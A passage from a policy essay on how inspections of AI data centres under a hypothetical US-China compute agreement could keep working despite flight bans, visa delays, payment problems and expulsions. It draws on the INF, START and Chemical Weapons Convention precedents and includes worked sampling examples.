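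The American rule of 19 November 2026 gives Washington more influence over such sites. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said that the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two requirements that matter here:

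- Suppliers need a licence for advanced computing items used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- They also need one for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parents.

Neither of these requirements bans inspections. A Chinese government inspector who counts chips in Malaysia is not a company using computing power. Re-running declared work is less certain. If a Chinese company did a significant amount of it under contract on American chips in Singapore, the data center's chip supplier could need a licence.

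The indirect effects could be larger. To comply, data centers will have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, and an inspectorate could use those records. But the rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to leave data centers that use American chips, perhaps for ones with Chinese hardware in countries less friendly to Washington. American inspectors might find those harder to enter. If US licences restricted who could go near the chips, a host that admitted Chinese inspectors might breach those restrictions.

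Taiwan would be the most difficult third party in the hypothetical crisis. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors would want to track chips from its factories. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, even though it does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest something similar for chips. But China claims Taiwan as its territory. In a blockade, China could insist that inspectors enter with its permission and by its route, as Russia did at Zaporizhzhia, and Taiwan would object for the same reasons Ukraine did.

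War can also damage the data centers themselves. Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Six months later, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain sites were effectively offline and that AWS could not recover the data in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Connecting flights through the Gulf are also risky. In June 2025 the Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar closed their airspace for several hours when Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar.

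If a data center were bombed, inspectors would have to search the wreckage and match serial numbers to account for its chips. Under the draft treaty, broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report chips as lost and install them elsewhere. If fighting or a closed airport kept inspectors away for months, the status of thousands of chips could be uncertain, much like that of the enriched uranium the IAEA has been unable to account for in Iran.

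### An invented example with 60 sites

The following calculation, which uses invented countries and numbers, shows how quickly blocked trips weaken inspections. Countries A and B each have 60 declared data centers, three of which violate the agreement. Each country's inspectors choose sites at random, never visit the same site twice in a year, and always recognize a violation at a site they visit.

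With 18 inspections, 42 sites go unvisited. The inspectors miss all three violators only if all three are among those 42, and the chance of this is 42/60 × 41/59 × 40/58, or 33.5 percent. They therefore have a 66.5 percent chance of finding at least one violator. With six inspections, that chance falls to 27.5 percent. It takes 13 inspections to raise it above 50 percent.

Suppose that B now closes its airspace to A's planes and delays its visas, while B's own inspectors travel as before:

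| Situation | A's chance of finding a violator in B | B's chance of finding a violator in A |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry out 18 inspections | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| A can carry out only 6 | 27.5% | 66.5% |
| A cannot carry out any | 0% | 66.5% |
| A closes its own sites in response | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, A still has a third of its inspections, but B is more likely than not to get away with all three violations for the year. A remains as exposed as before. The last row resembles how New START inspections ended. Retaliating would restore parity but give A no information about B.

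Spreading inspections over several years would make up for the loss only if the violations lasted. If the same three sites cheated throughout, six inspections a year for three years, with no site visited twice, would again give a 66.5 percent chance of inspecting at least one of them. But a four-month training run would end long before the three years were over.

Visa refusals can also make inspections less effective without reducing their number. If B refused visas to A's best engineers, it could truthfully say that it had not canceled any visits, but the remaining inspectors might miss half the violations at the sites they visited. Eighteen visits would then have a 38.8 percent chance of exposing a violator, and six visits would have a 14.4 percent chance.

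Which sites inspectors can't reach matters as much as how many. Suppose that 20 of B's 60 data centers are in a region whose only suitable airport has closed to foreigners, and that B does its forbidden work in three of them. A could carry out all 18 inspections at the other 40 sites, with its best engineers, and have no chance of finding that work. Satellite images or an informant might tell A where to look, and a challenge inspection of a suspected site is much more useful than a random one, but the inspectors would still need a way to get there. A also could not easily tell whether B had closed the airport because of the crisis or to hide the three data centers.

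## Rules that could keep inspectors travelling

When a host country closes an airport, the inspecting party needs another way in, and it needs to find out whether the closure is genuine. Travel rules can remove real obstacles, such as a bank's refusal to handle a payment for fuel, and can expose false ones by leaving a reluctant government without an excuse. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties contain versions of most of the rules below, but nobody has yet tried them for data center inspections.

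### Exceptions written before a crisis

A carve-out is an exception in a sanctions, flight or visa rule for a named purpose. The American flight ban of 2022 had one for inspection airplanes, while the allied bans either let officials decide whether to exempt them or did not provide for them. Parties to an AI agreement could promise to include the same carve-out in every restriction they adopt later. It would cover the people on the inspector and aircrew lists, aircraft with a standing clearance number, agreed equipment, and payments for any of these. A bank clerk or border guard could then check a list instead of judging what counts as an inspection.

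The sanctions exception for humanitarian aid could be a model for one covering inspectors. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted a single exception for aid that applied to the asset freezes in all its sanctions regimes. The US Treasury added matching licences to many of its own sanctions programs within two weeks.

Visa rules also need deadlines. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires member states to issue entry and transit visas to accepted inspectors within 48 hours of an application. Security checks on a Chinese engineer can take weeks, so a 48-hour limit would be a large change. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, so no government has had to meet the deadline.

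The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has useful rules against excluding inspectors at the last minute. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a state reject any proposed inspector without giving a reason, whereas New START allows rejection on only three grounds. But an objection to an inspector the state has already accepted takes effect only after 30 days, and once the state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot have anyone removed from that team. It must also accept enough inspectors to allow rotation, and the head of the inspectorate can refer a shortage to the convention's executive council.

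An AI agreement could set such a minimum for each specialism. If a host had to accept at least 20 people able to audit training code, it could no longer approve 90 percent of a list and reject everyone who could do the hardest work.

Exceptions for data center inspections would have to be broader than those for missile bases. They would need to cover what inspectors see as well as what they carry, so that the American rule on deemed exports did not stop an inspection. They would also need to let contractors deal with a sanctioned company that owns an inspected site. Any visa bans and asset freezes that the agreement itself provided for would need the same exceptions.

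Payments can fail even when they are legal. Washington temporarily eased sanctions for President Putin's visit to Alaska in August 2025, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC that the Russians had to offer cash for jet fuel because they could not use the American banking system, The Moscow Times reported. NBC put the cost of fueling one long-haul aircraft at about $85,000. If a presidential visit had this problem, a team of ten inspectors could expect it too, unless a bank had agreed in advance to handle their payments.

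Governments can also repeal an exception. In the United States, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in domestic law. After such a change, the other party could cite its date and text, which Russia could not do in August 2022.

### Duties for countries on the route

Exemptions in the parties' own laws do not open third countries' airspace. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem because almost every country belongs to it. Within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, each member must give them entry or transit visas valid for at least two years.

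The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex gives inspectors travelling through other member states the same protection that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives diplomats in transit. The transit country must treat them as inviolable and grant whatever immunity they need to complete the journey. Diplomats have this protection only if they hold any visa the country requires, so the duty to issue visas matters as much as the immunity. The annex also protects the team's papers, samples and approved equipment in transit. Under similar rules, a Russian team could have changed planes in Istanbul without worrying that police would search its notes.

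The convention is weaker on aircraft. Only the country with the inspection site has to issue a standing clearance number. Members whose territory inspectors must cross "shall facilitate such transit," but this requirement appears in a paragraph about sites that a team can reach only by crossing another country after landing. A government that wanted to keep its airspace closed could argue that the requirement doesn't cover overflight on the way to the point of entry, although a lawyer could argue that it does. In 2022, such rules would have answered Russia's complaint about transit visas but would not have settled its complaint about airspace.

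A stronger model comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Some of the American missiles and their support facilities were in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, so Soviet inspectors had to go there. Three days after signing the treaty, Washington concluded a separate agreement with the five governments. Its text, in the US Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, set these deadlines for the host countries:

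| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Object to a proposed Soviet inspector because of a crime or past expulsion | 15 days |
| Issue visas valid for at least 24 months | 25 days |
| Approve an inspection airplane's flight plan | 90 minutes after the United States passed on the notice |
| Get the team to the site | 9 hours after the Soviet Union named it |
| Meet the United States to discuss a problem | 5 days after a request |

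The hosts also waived customs duties on inspection equipment. The United States paid for the aircraft servicing, meals and lodging it requested from them.

The five governments took on no duties under the INF Treaty. The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for carrying out its obligations at American facilities on their territory. If Belgium had held up a Soviet team, the Soviet Union could have held the United States responsible. The United States had given no such guarantee in 2022, so it could treat Canadian and Norwegian airspace as other governments' responsibility.

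The 1987 agreement did not cover countries that Soviet planes only flew over. It gave a plane bound for Greenham Common in England no right to cross Denmark, which had not signed. The plane had no right to cross the Netherlands either, because only the country with the inspection site had to approve the flight plan. An AI agreement would need to combine the chemical convention's transit visas and immunity with the INF deadlines, and extend all of these to countries on the route. It should also let a plane leave after an emergency landing.

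Finding signatories would be harder than in 1987. The five European governments had a strong interest in a treaty that would eliminate Soviet missiles aimed at them. Japan or Singapore might gain little from letting Chinese and American inspectors pass through, though the parties could offer access to inspection results in return. Duties to allow transit would matter most for inspecting data centers in third countries and for teams on commercial flights, since government planes can fly between China and the United States over the open ocean.

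If an ally will not sign, a treaty could at least require the inspected party to show that it tried. The chemical convention requires a member with a facility on a non-member's territory to take all necessary measures to secure access for inspectors and, if it fails, to demonstrate that it took them. A similar rule in New START would have required the United States to produce its requests to Canada and the European governments. Producing them would have removed part of Russia's argument, and having none to produce would have given Russia a documented complaint.

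### Letting the host or a neutral carrier fly the team

If Russian inspectors had taken a commercial flight to Istanbul, an American government plane could have picked them up there and flown them across Europe, because the European bans did not apply to American government planes. The United States would also have bought the fuel. This would have been a simple way around several of Russia's complaints, and Washington could have offered it without asking its allies to change their rules.

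Under New START, the host country already transported inspectors from the point of entry to the base. The Open Skies Treaty went further and let the observed country insist on supplying the aircraft for the observation flight. The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* to the earlier START treaty contains a compromise that let the visitors keep their own plane while the host watched where it went. When a cargo plane flew directly to the airport of a monitored missile plant, the host could put a navigator and a radio operator on board at the last airfield outside its airspace.

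Inspectors would have good reason to dislike flying on their hosts' planes, because the hosts could listen to conversations, tamper with equipment or arrive late. Sealed cases would protect the equipment, and the inspectors could leave sensitive papers at home. The agreement could set a pickup deadline and let the team use another carrier if the plane did not come by then. The flight would reveal little about the inspection site if, as under New START, the team named the site only after landing.

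A host can also use transport to gain control over inspections. In January 1993 Iraq barred UN weapons inspectors from arriving on UN aircraft and suggested that they use Iraqi ones, although Iraq was under an air embargo. The UN refused. A host's offer to fly inspectors should therefore supplement, and never replace, their right to use their own aircraft.

Neutral carriers avoid some of this mistrust. The IAEA chartered planes for its inspectors in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped many scheduled flights. But under the EU ban, an Emirati plane chartered by Moscow would have needed the same permission as a Russian one. Chartering through a joint commission of the two parties would have been safer, provided that neither party controlled the aircraft. A carrier might still pull out if its insurer objected or if it feared sanctions, so the parties would need a second one under contract.

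Payments could follow START's example. According to the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 14 to the Inspection Protocol* (2002), each side sent the other a list every three months of the fuel, lodging and other services it had provided. The two sides then compared the lists category by category, and neither paid if the amounts were comparable. Otherwise, the side that had spent more billed the other for the difference, due within 30 days. Some services had fixed prices, such as $15,000 for a flight carrying resident monitors between a point of entry and a plant.

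For aircraft, New START replaced this ledger with on-the-spot payment by the plane's commander. The American negotiators expected commanders to use charge cards, which was quicker and seemed more modern, but meant that a dispute with Visa or Mastercard could interfere with a nuclear inspection. Under the ledger, if both sides had made nine trips and taken on 90 tonnes of fuel each time, the bills would have canceled out. If one had made nine trips and the other six, the difference would have been 270 tonnes, or roughly $300,000 at 2022 prices.

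A prepaid account could cover that difference. Each party would deposit a year's likely costs with a bank in a neutral country, and the joint commission would pay suppliers from the account. The sums are manageable, since nine refuelings would cost about $900,000. The parties would have to license the account before a crisis, because a new asset freeze could otherwise catch the deposit. Governments can release frozen money for a narrow purpose when they want to. In January 2022, with American approval, South Korea paid Iran's overdue UN contributions from Iranian funds frozen in Korean banks. Dollar payments usually pass through American banks, so an account held only in dollars would let one party block the other. The commission should therefore hold at least two currencies in two banks.

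### Inspectors who live at the site

Inspectors already in the country do not need a flight when a crisis begins. Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, roughly 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived in Magna, Utah, near a plant that had made motors for the American Pershing II missile. They watched the gates around the clock and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

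The Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, as Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* records. The Votkinsk plant kept making the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. Inspectors who visited only occasionally could not have ruled out that the plant was shipping some banned stages among the permitted ones.

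The resident monitors could report a problem as it happened, though they could not always prevent it. In March 1990, during an argument over a new American X-ray machine, Soviet officials moved missiles out of Votkinsk without letting them image the missiles. Washington knew at once and protested, and the two governments soon agreed on procedures.

Resident inspectors would reduce travel to data centers. In the earlier example, with four inspectors at each of 60 sites, one-year postings would cut arrivals from 1,440 a year to 240. If one of the four went home every three months, a three-month travel ban would still leave three inspectors at each site. They could watch for chips passing through the gates, check seals and replace broken sensors. To detect a forbidden training run, they would also need the site's power and network records.

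Resident monitors live in the host country for months, and governments worry that some will spy. INF monitors needed permission even for leisure trips, which could go no more than 50 kilometers from the site. START gave its monitors' living quarters the same protection as a diplomat's home, but made the monitors easier to reject than visiting inspectors. A host could reject a visiting inspector only on a few listed grounds, whereas the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let it reject a proposed monitor simply as "unacceptable."

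Expulsion is the greatest danger to resident inspectors. Governments regularly expel dozens of diplomats in a crisis, and a host could send every monitor home within a few days. It could then lawfully bar them from returning as visiting inspectors, since both START and New START allowed a country to reject inspectors it had previously expelled. A country with only 30 people able to audit training code could be left with no one qualified to send.

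Three changes would limit the damage from expulsions. The host could expel a monitor only for a listed offence, the monitor would stay until a replacement arrived unless there was an immediate danger, and an expulsion outside these rules would not count against the person later. A determined government could still expel monitors, but since they would already be at the gate, this would clearly be a refusal, and the host could hardly attribute it to restrictions on Canadian airspace.

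Resident monitoring can also lose support when only one side has monitors. By 2009 Russia no longer had monitors at an American plant and saw the American presence at Votkinsk as one-sided. The American monitors left that December, when START expired. Under New START, Russia gave notice 48 hours before new solid-fuel missiles left plants such as Votkinsk, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The notices required no travel, but the United States had to trust them or check them by other means.

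### Devices that report between visits

Cameras, power meters, network taps and seals can keep recording when inspectors cannot enter the country. The IAEA has used sealed cameras in nuclear plants for decades, and many of its devices now send data to Vienna. The equipment for an AI agreement is less mature. Power meters and cameras are ordinary products, but nobody has shown that a complete set of sensors and network taps would stay reliable if the government that owns the building tried to falsify the data.

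Reports from the chips themselves are further from being usable. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that data center operators could install to monitor their chips, including their location. This could help an operator find stolen hardware, but it would be poor evidence against that operator, who could choose not to install it. A chip's location also does not reveal what the chip has been computing. Reports used to verify a treaty would need security that the chip's owner could not defeat, which existing confidential computing does not reliably provide.

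Host governments will also resist devices that send detailed data abroad. One solution is to keep the full record in the building and send out a daily message in a fixed format. The message could contain the state of the seals, the site's total power use and a hash, a short code computed from the whole record. Changing the record later would produce a different code, so inspectors could detect the change on their next visit. Host officials could read each message before it left, and it would be too short to carry a model or a useful amount of source code.

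The hash would protect a record from later changes, but it would not prove that the sensor readings were accurate. An operator might feed a power meter a false signal or route traffic around a tap, so someone would still have to inspect the wiring.

Repairs would need visits too. If a data center had 1,000 monitoring devices and 2 percent failed each year, about five would fail during a 90-day travel ban. An operator who wanted a gap in the record could break another and report it as a failure. Spare devices would help. The data center could store them under the inspecting party's own locks and seals, as the *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed at New START's points of entry, and host staff could replace a failed device while inspectors watched by video.

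A host can also withhold the recordings. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the data from some of its monitoring equipment, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency could say exactly when its knowledge ended but could not reconstruct what happened afterwards.

Daily messages would give much earlier warning of a refusal than visits every few months. A missing message might mean only a broken cable, but if the operator could not restore the messages within, for example, four days, the agreement could require it to switch off the affected chips until inspectors arrived. This resembles the shutdown rule that Scher and colleagues propose, but a missed report would trigger it, which would leave the parties less to argue about. Two maintenance visits a year by teams of four would then require 480 arrivals at the 60 sites, a third of the number in the earlier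 example.

### When only one side can travel

These precautions will not remove every obstacle. New START provided little remedy for a party whose inspectors could not travel while the other side's could. When a team canceled a visit because of events beyond anyone's control, the inspection did not count against the yearly quota, but this did not help if the obstacle lasted all year.

Under START, inspections could stop on both sides if one party dispersed its nuclear forces from their bases in an emergency. Each flight by an inspection airplane then needed separate agreement through diplomatic channels. The rule was fair to both militaries, but it could halt inspections when the two governments trusted each other least.

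A better rule would begin with a blocked trip. The complaining party would have to announce a visit and identify the measure that stopped it, so a general grievance about sanctions would not be enough. The timetable might look like this, with the meeting deadline copied from the INF agreement of 1987:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A measure blocks an announced trip, and the inspecting party files a complaint |
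| 2 | The inspected party offers a route, a permit or a way to pay |
| 5 | The two sides meet if the offer is not acceptable |
| 10 | Three transport experts from neutral countries publish their view on whether the offer would work |
| 11 | The inspecting party uses the offer, or temporary limits begin if the experts found that it would not work |

New START allowed 45 days to convene its Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had no outside experts. The United States and China would probably reject a panel of outside experts with binding powers. They might accept one that could only publish findings about flights and payments, since these would be less sensitive than a ruling on whether a country had cheated.

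The temporary limits would keep the number of inspections equal on both sides. If real obstacles allowed country A to complete only six visits, country B would also be limited to six until the obstacles disappeared. Similarly, under New START, the two sides exchanged telemetry on equal numbers of missile launches, up to five a year.

A government that does not want visitors could exploit matching by sending few inspectors itself and claiming that they cannot travel. The requirement to attempt a trip would make this harder, and a minimum number of inspections would limit what the government could gain. In the invented example of 60 sites, a minimum of nine visits a year would give each side about a 39 percent chance of finding a violator, compared with 27.5 percent for six.

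Matching also puts no pressure on a government that blocks the other side's inspectors and does not care about sending its own. Here the agreement would need a different consequence, such as treating a block that continues after the experts' finding as a violation. Where possible, the parties should raise the lower number of inspections before reducing the higher one, for instance by letting the blocked party carry visits into the next year or inspect more sites on each trip. The extra visits might still come too late to catch a short training run.

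Finally, neither side should be able to close all its sites at once. Russia did so in 2022 by invoking a temporary exemption clause that stated no limit on the number of sites or the length of the exemption. An AI agreement could require a reason specific to the site, cap exemptions at 10 percent of sites and end each one after 30 days unless the other party agreed to extend it. A host with 60 sites could then close six. It might choose the six it wanted to hide, so monitoring devices would have to stay on during the exemption and inspectors should have the right to visit as soon as it ended.

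### Willingness and open refusal

The remedies differ in how well they overcome real obstacles and expose false ones:

| Remedy | Removes a real obstacle? | Exposes a false one? |
|---|---|---|
| Carve-outs | Yes, in the parties' own laws, though banks may still refuse | Partly, if the text is public and clear |
| Duties for transit states | Yes, where those states sign and comply | Partly, since a refusal may come from a third country |
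| Host or neutral transport | Yes, for most airspace and fuel problems | Yes, if the inspecting party rejects a workable offer |
| Prepaid account | Yes, if the parties license it in advance | Yes, for complaints about payment |
| Resident inspectors | Yes, until they need replacing | Yes, because the host must expel them |
| Remote monitoring | For a limited time, if the devices work | Yes, if reports stop without a good reason |
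| Rules for unequal access | No, but they limit the harm | Yes, by requiring an attempted trip and a quick finding |

Host transport looks like the best value. It needs no new technology and little money, and either government can offer it without waiting for a third country. Remote monitoring could eventually spare inspectors more journeys, but negotiators should not count on it until it has withstood serious attempts to defeat it.

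None of these rules would make a government want inspectors. By February 2023 Russia had tied inspections to the war in Ukraine, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites even though they could already reach Bushehr. A prepaid fuel account would not have changed either decision. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that diplomats should focus on the political bargain and expect the travel arrangements to follow from it.

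But an excuse is useful to the government that makes it. American analysts thought the Kremlin expected its travel complaints to help it stall and shift the blame. Russia closed its sites to inspectors more than six months before it suspended the treaty. If Washington had publicly offered a plane from Istanbul and free fuel in August 2022, Russia would have had to accept, find a fault in the offer or refuse openly, and the United States would have learned sooner whether travel was the real obstacle.

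Open refusal also has drawbacks. It is harder to take back than a vague complaint about visas, which a government can drop quietly, and it may bring retaliation. In October 2022 Russia was still reporting progress on the practical questions, and an ultimatum might have ended those talks earlier. With missiles, waiting a few months was probably worth the risk, since neither side could greatly expand its arsenal in that time. But a forbidden training run could finish within six months, so the parties to an AI agreement would have much more reason to demand an early answer.
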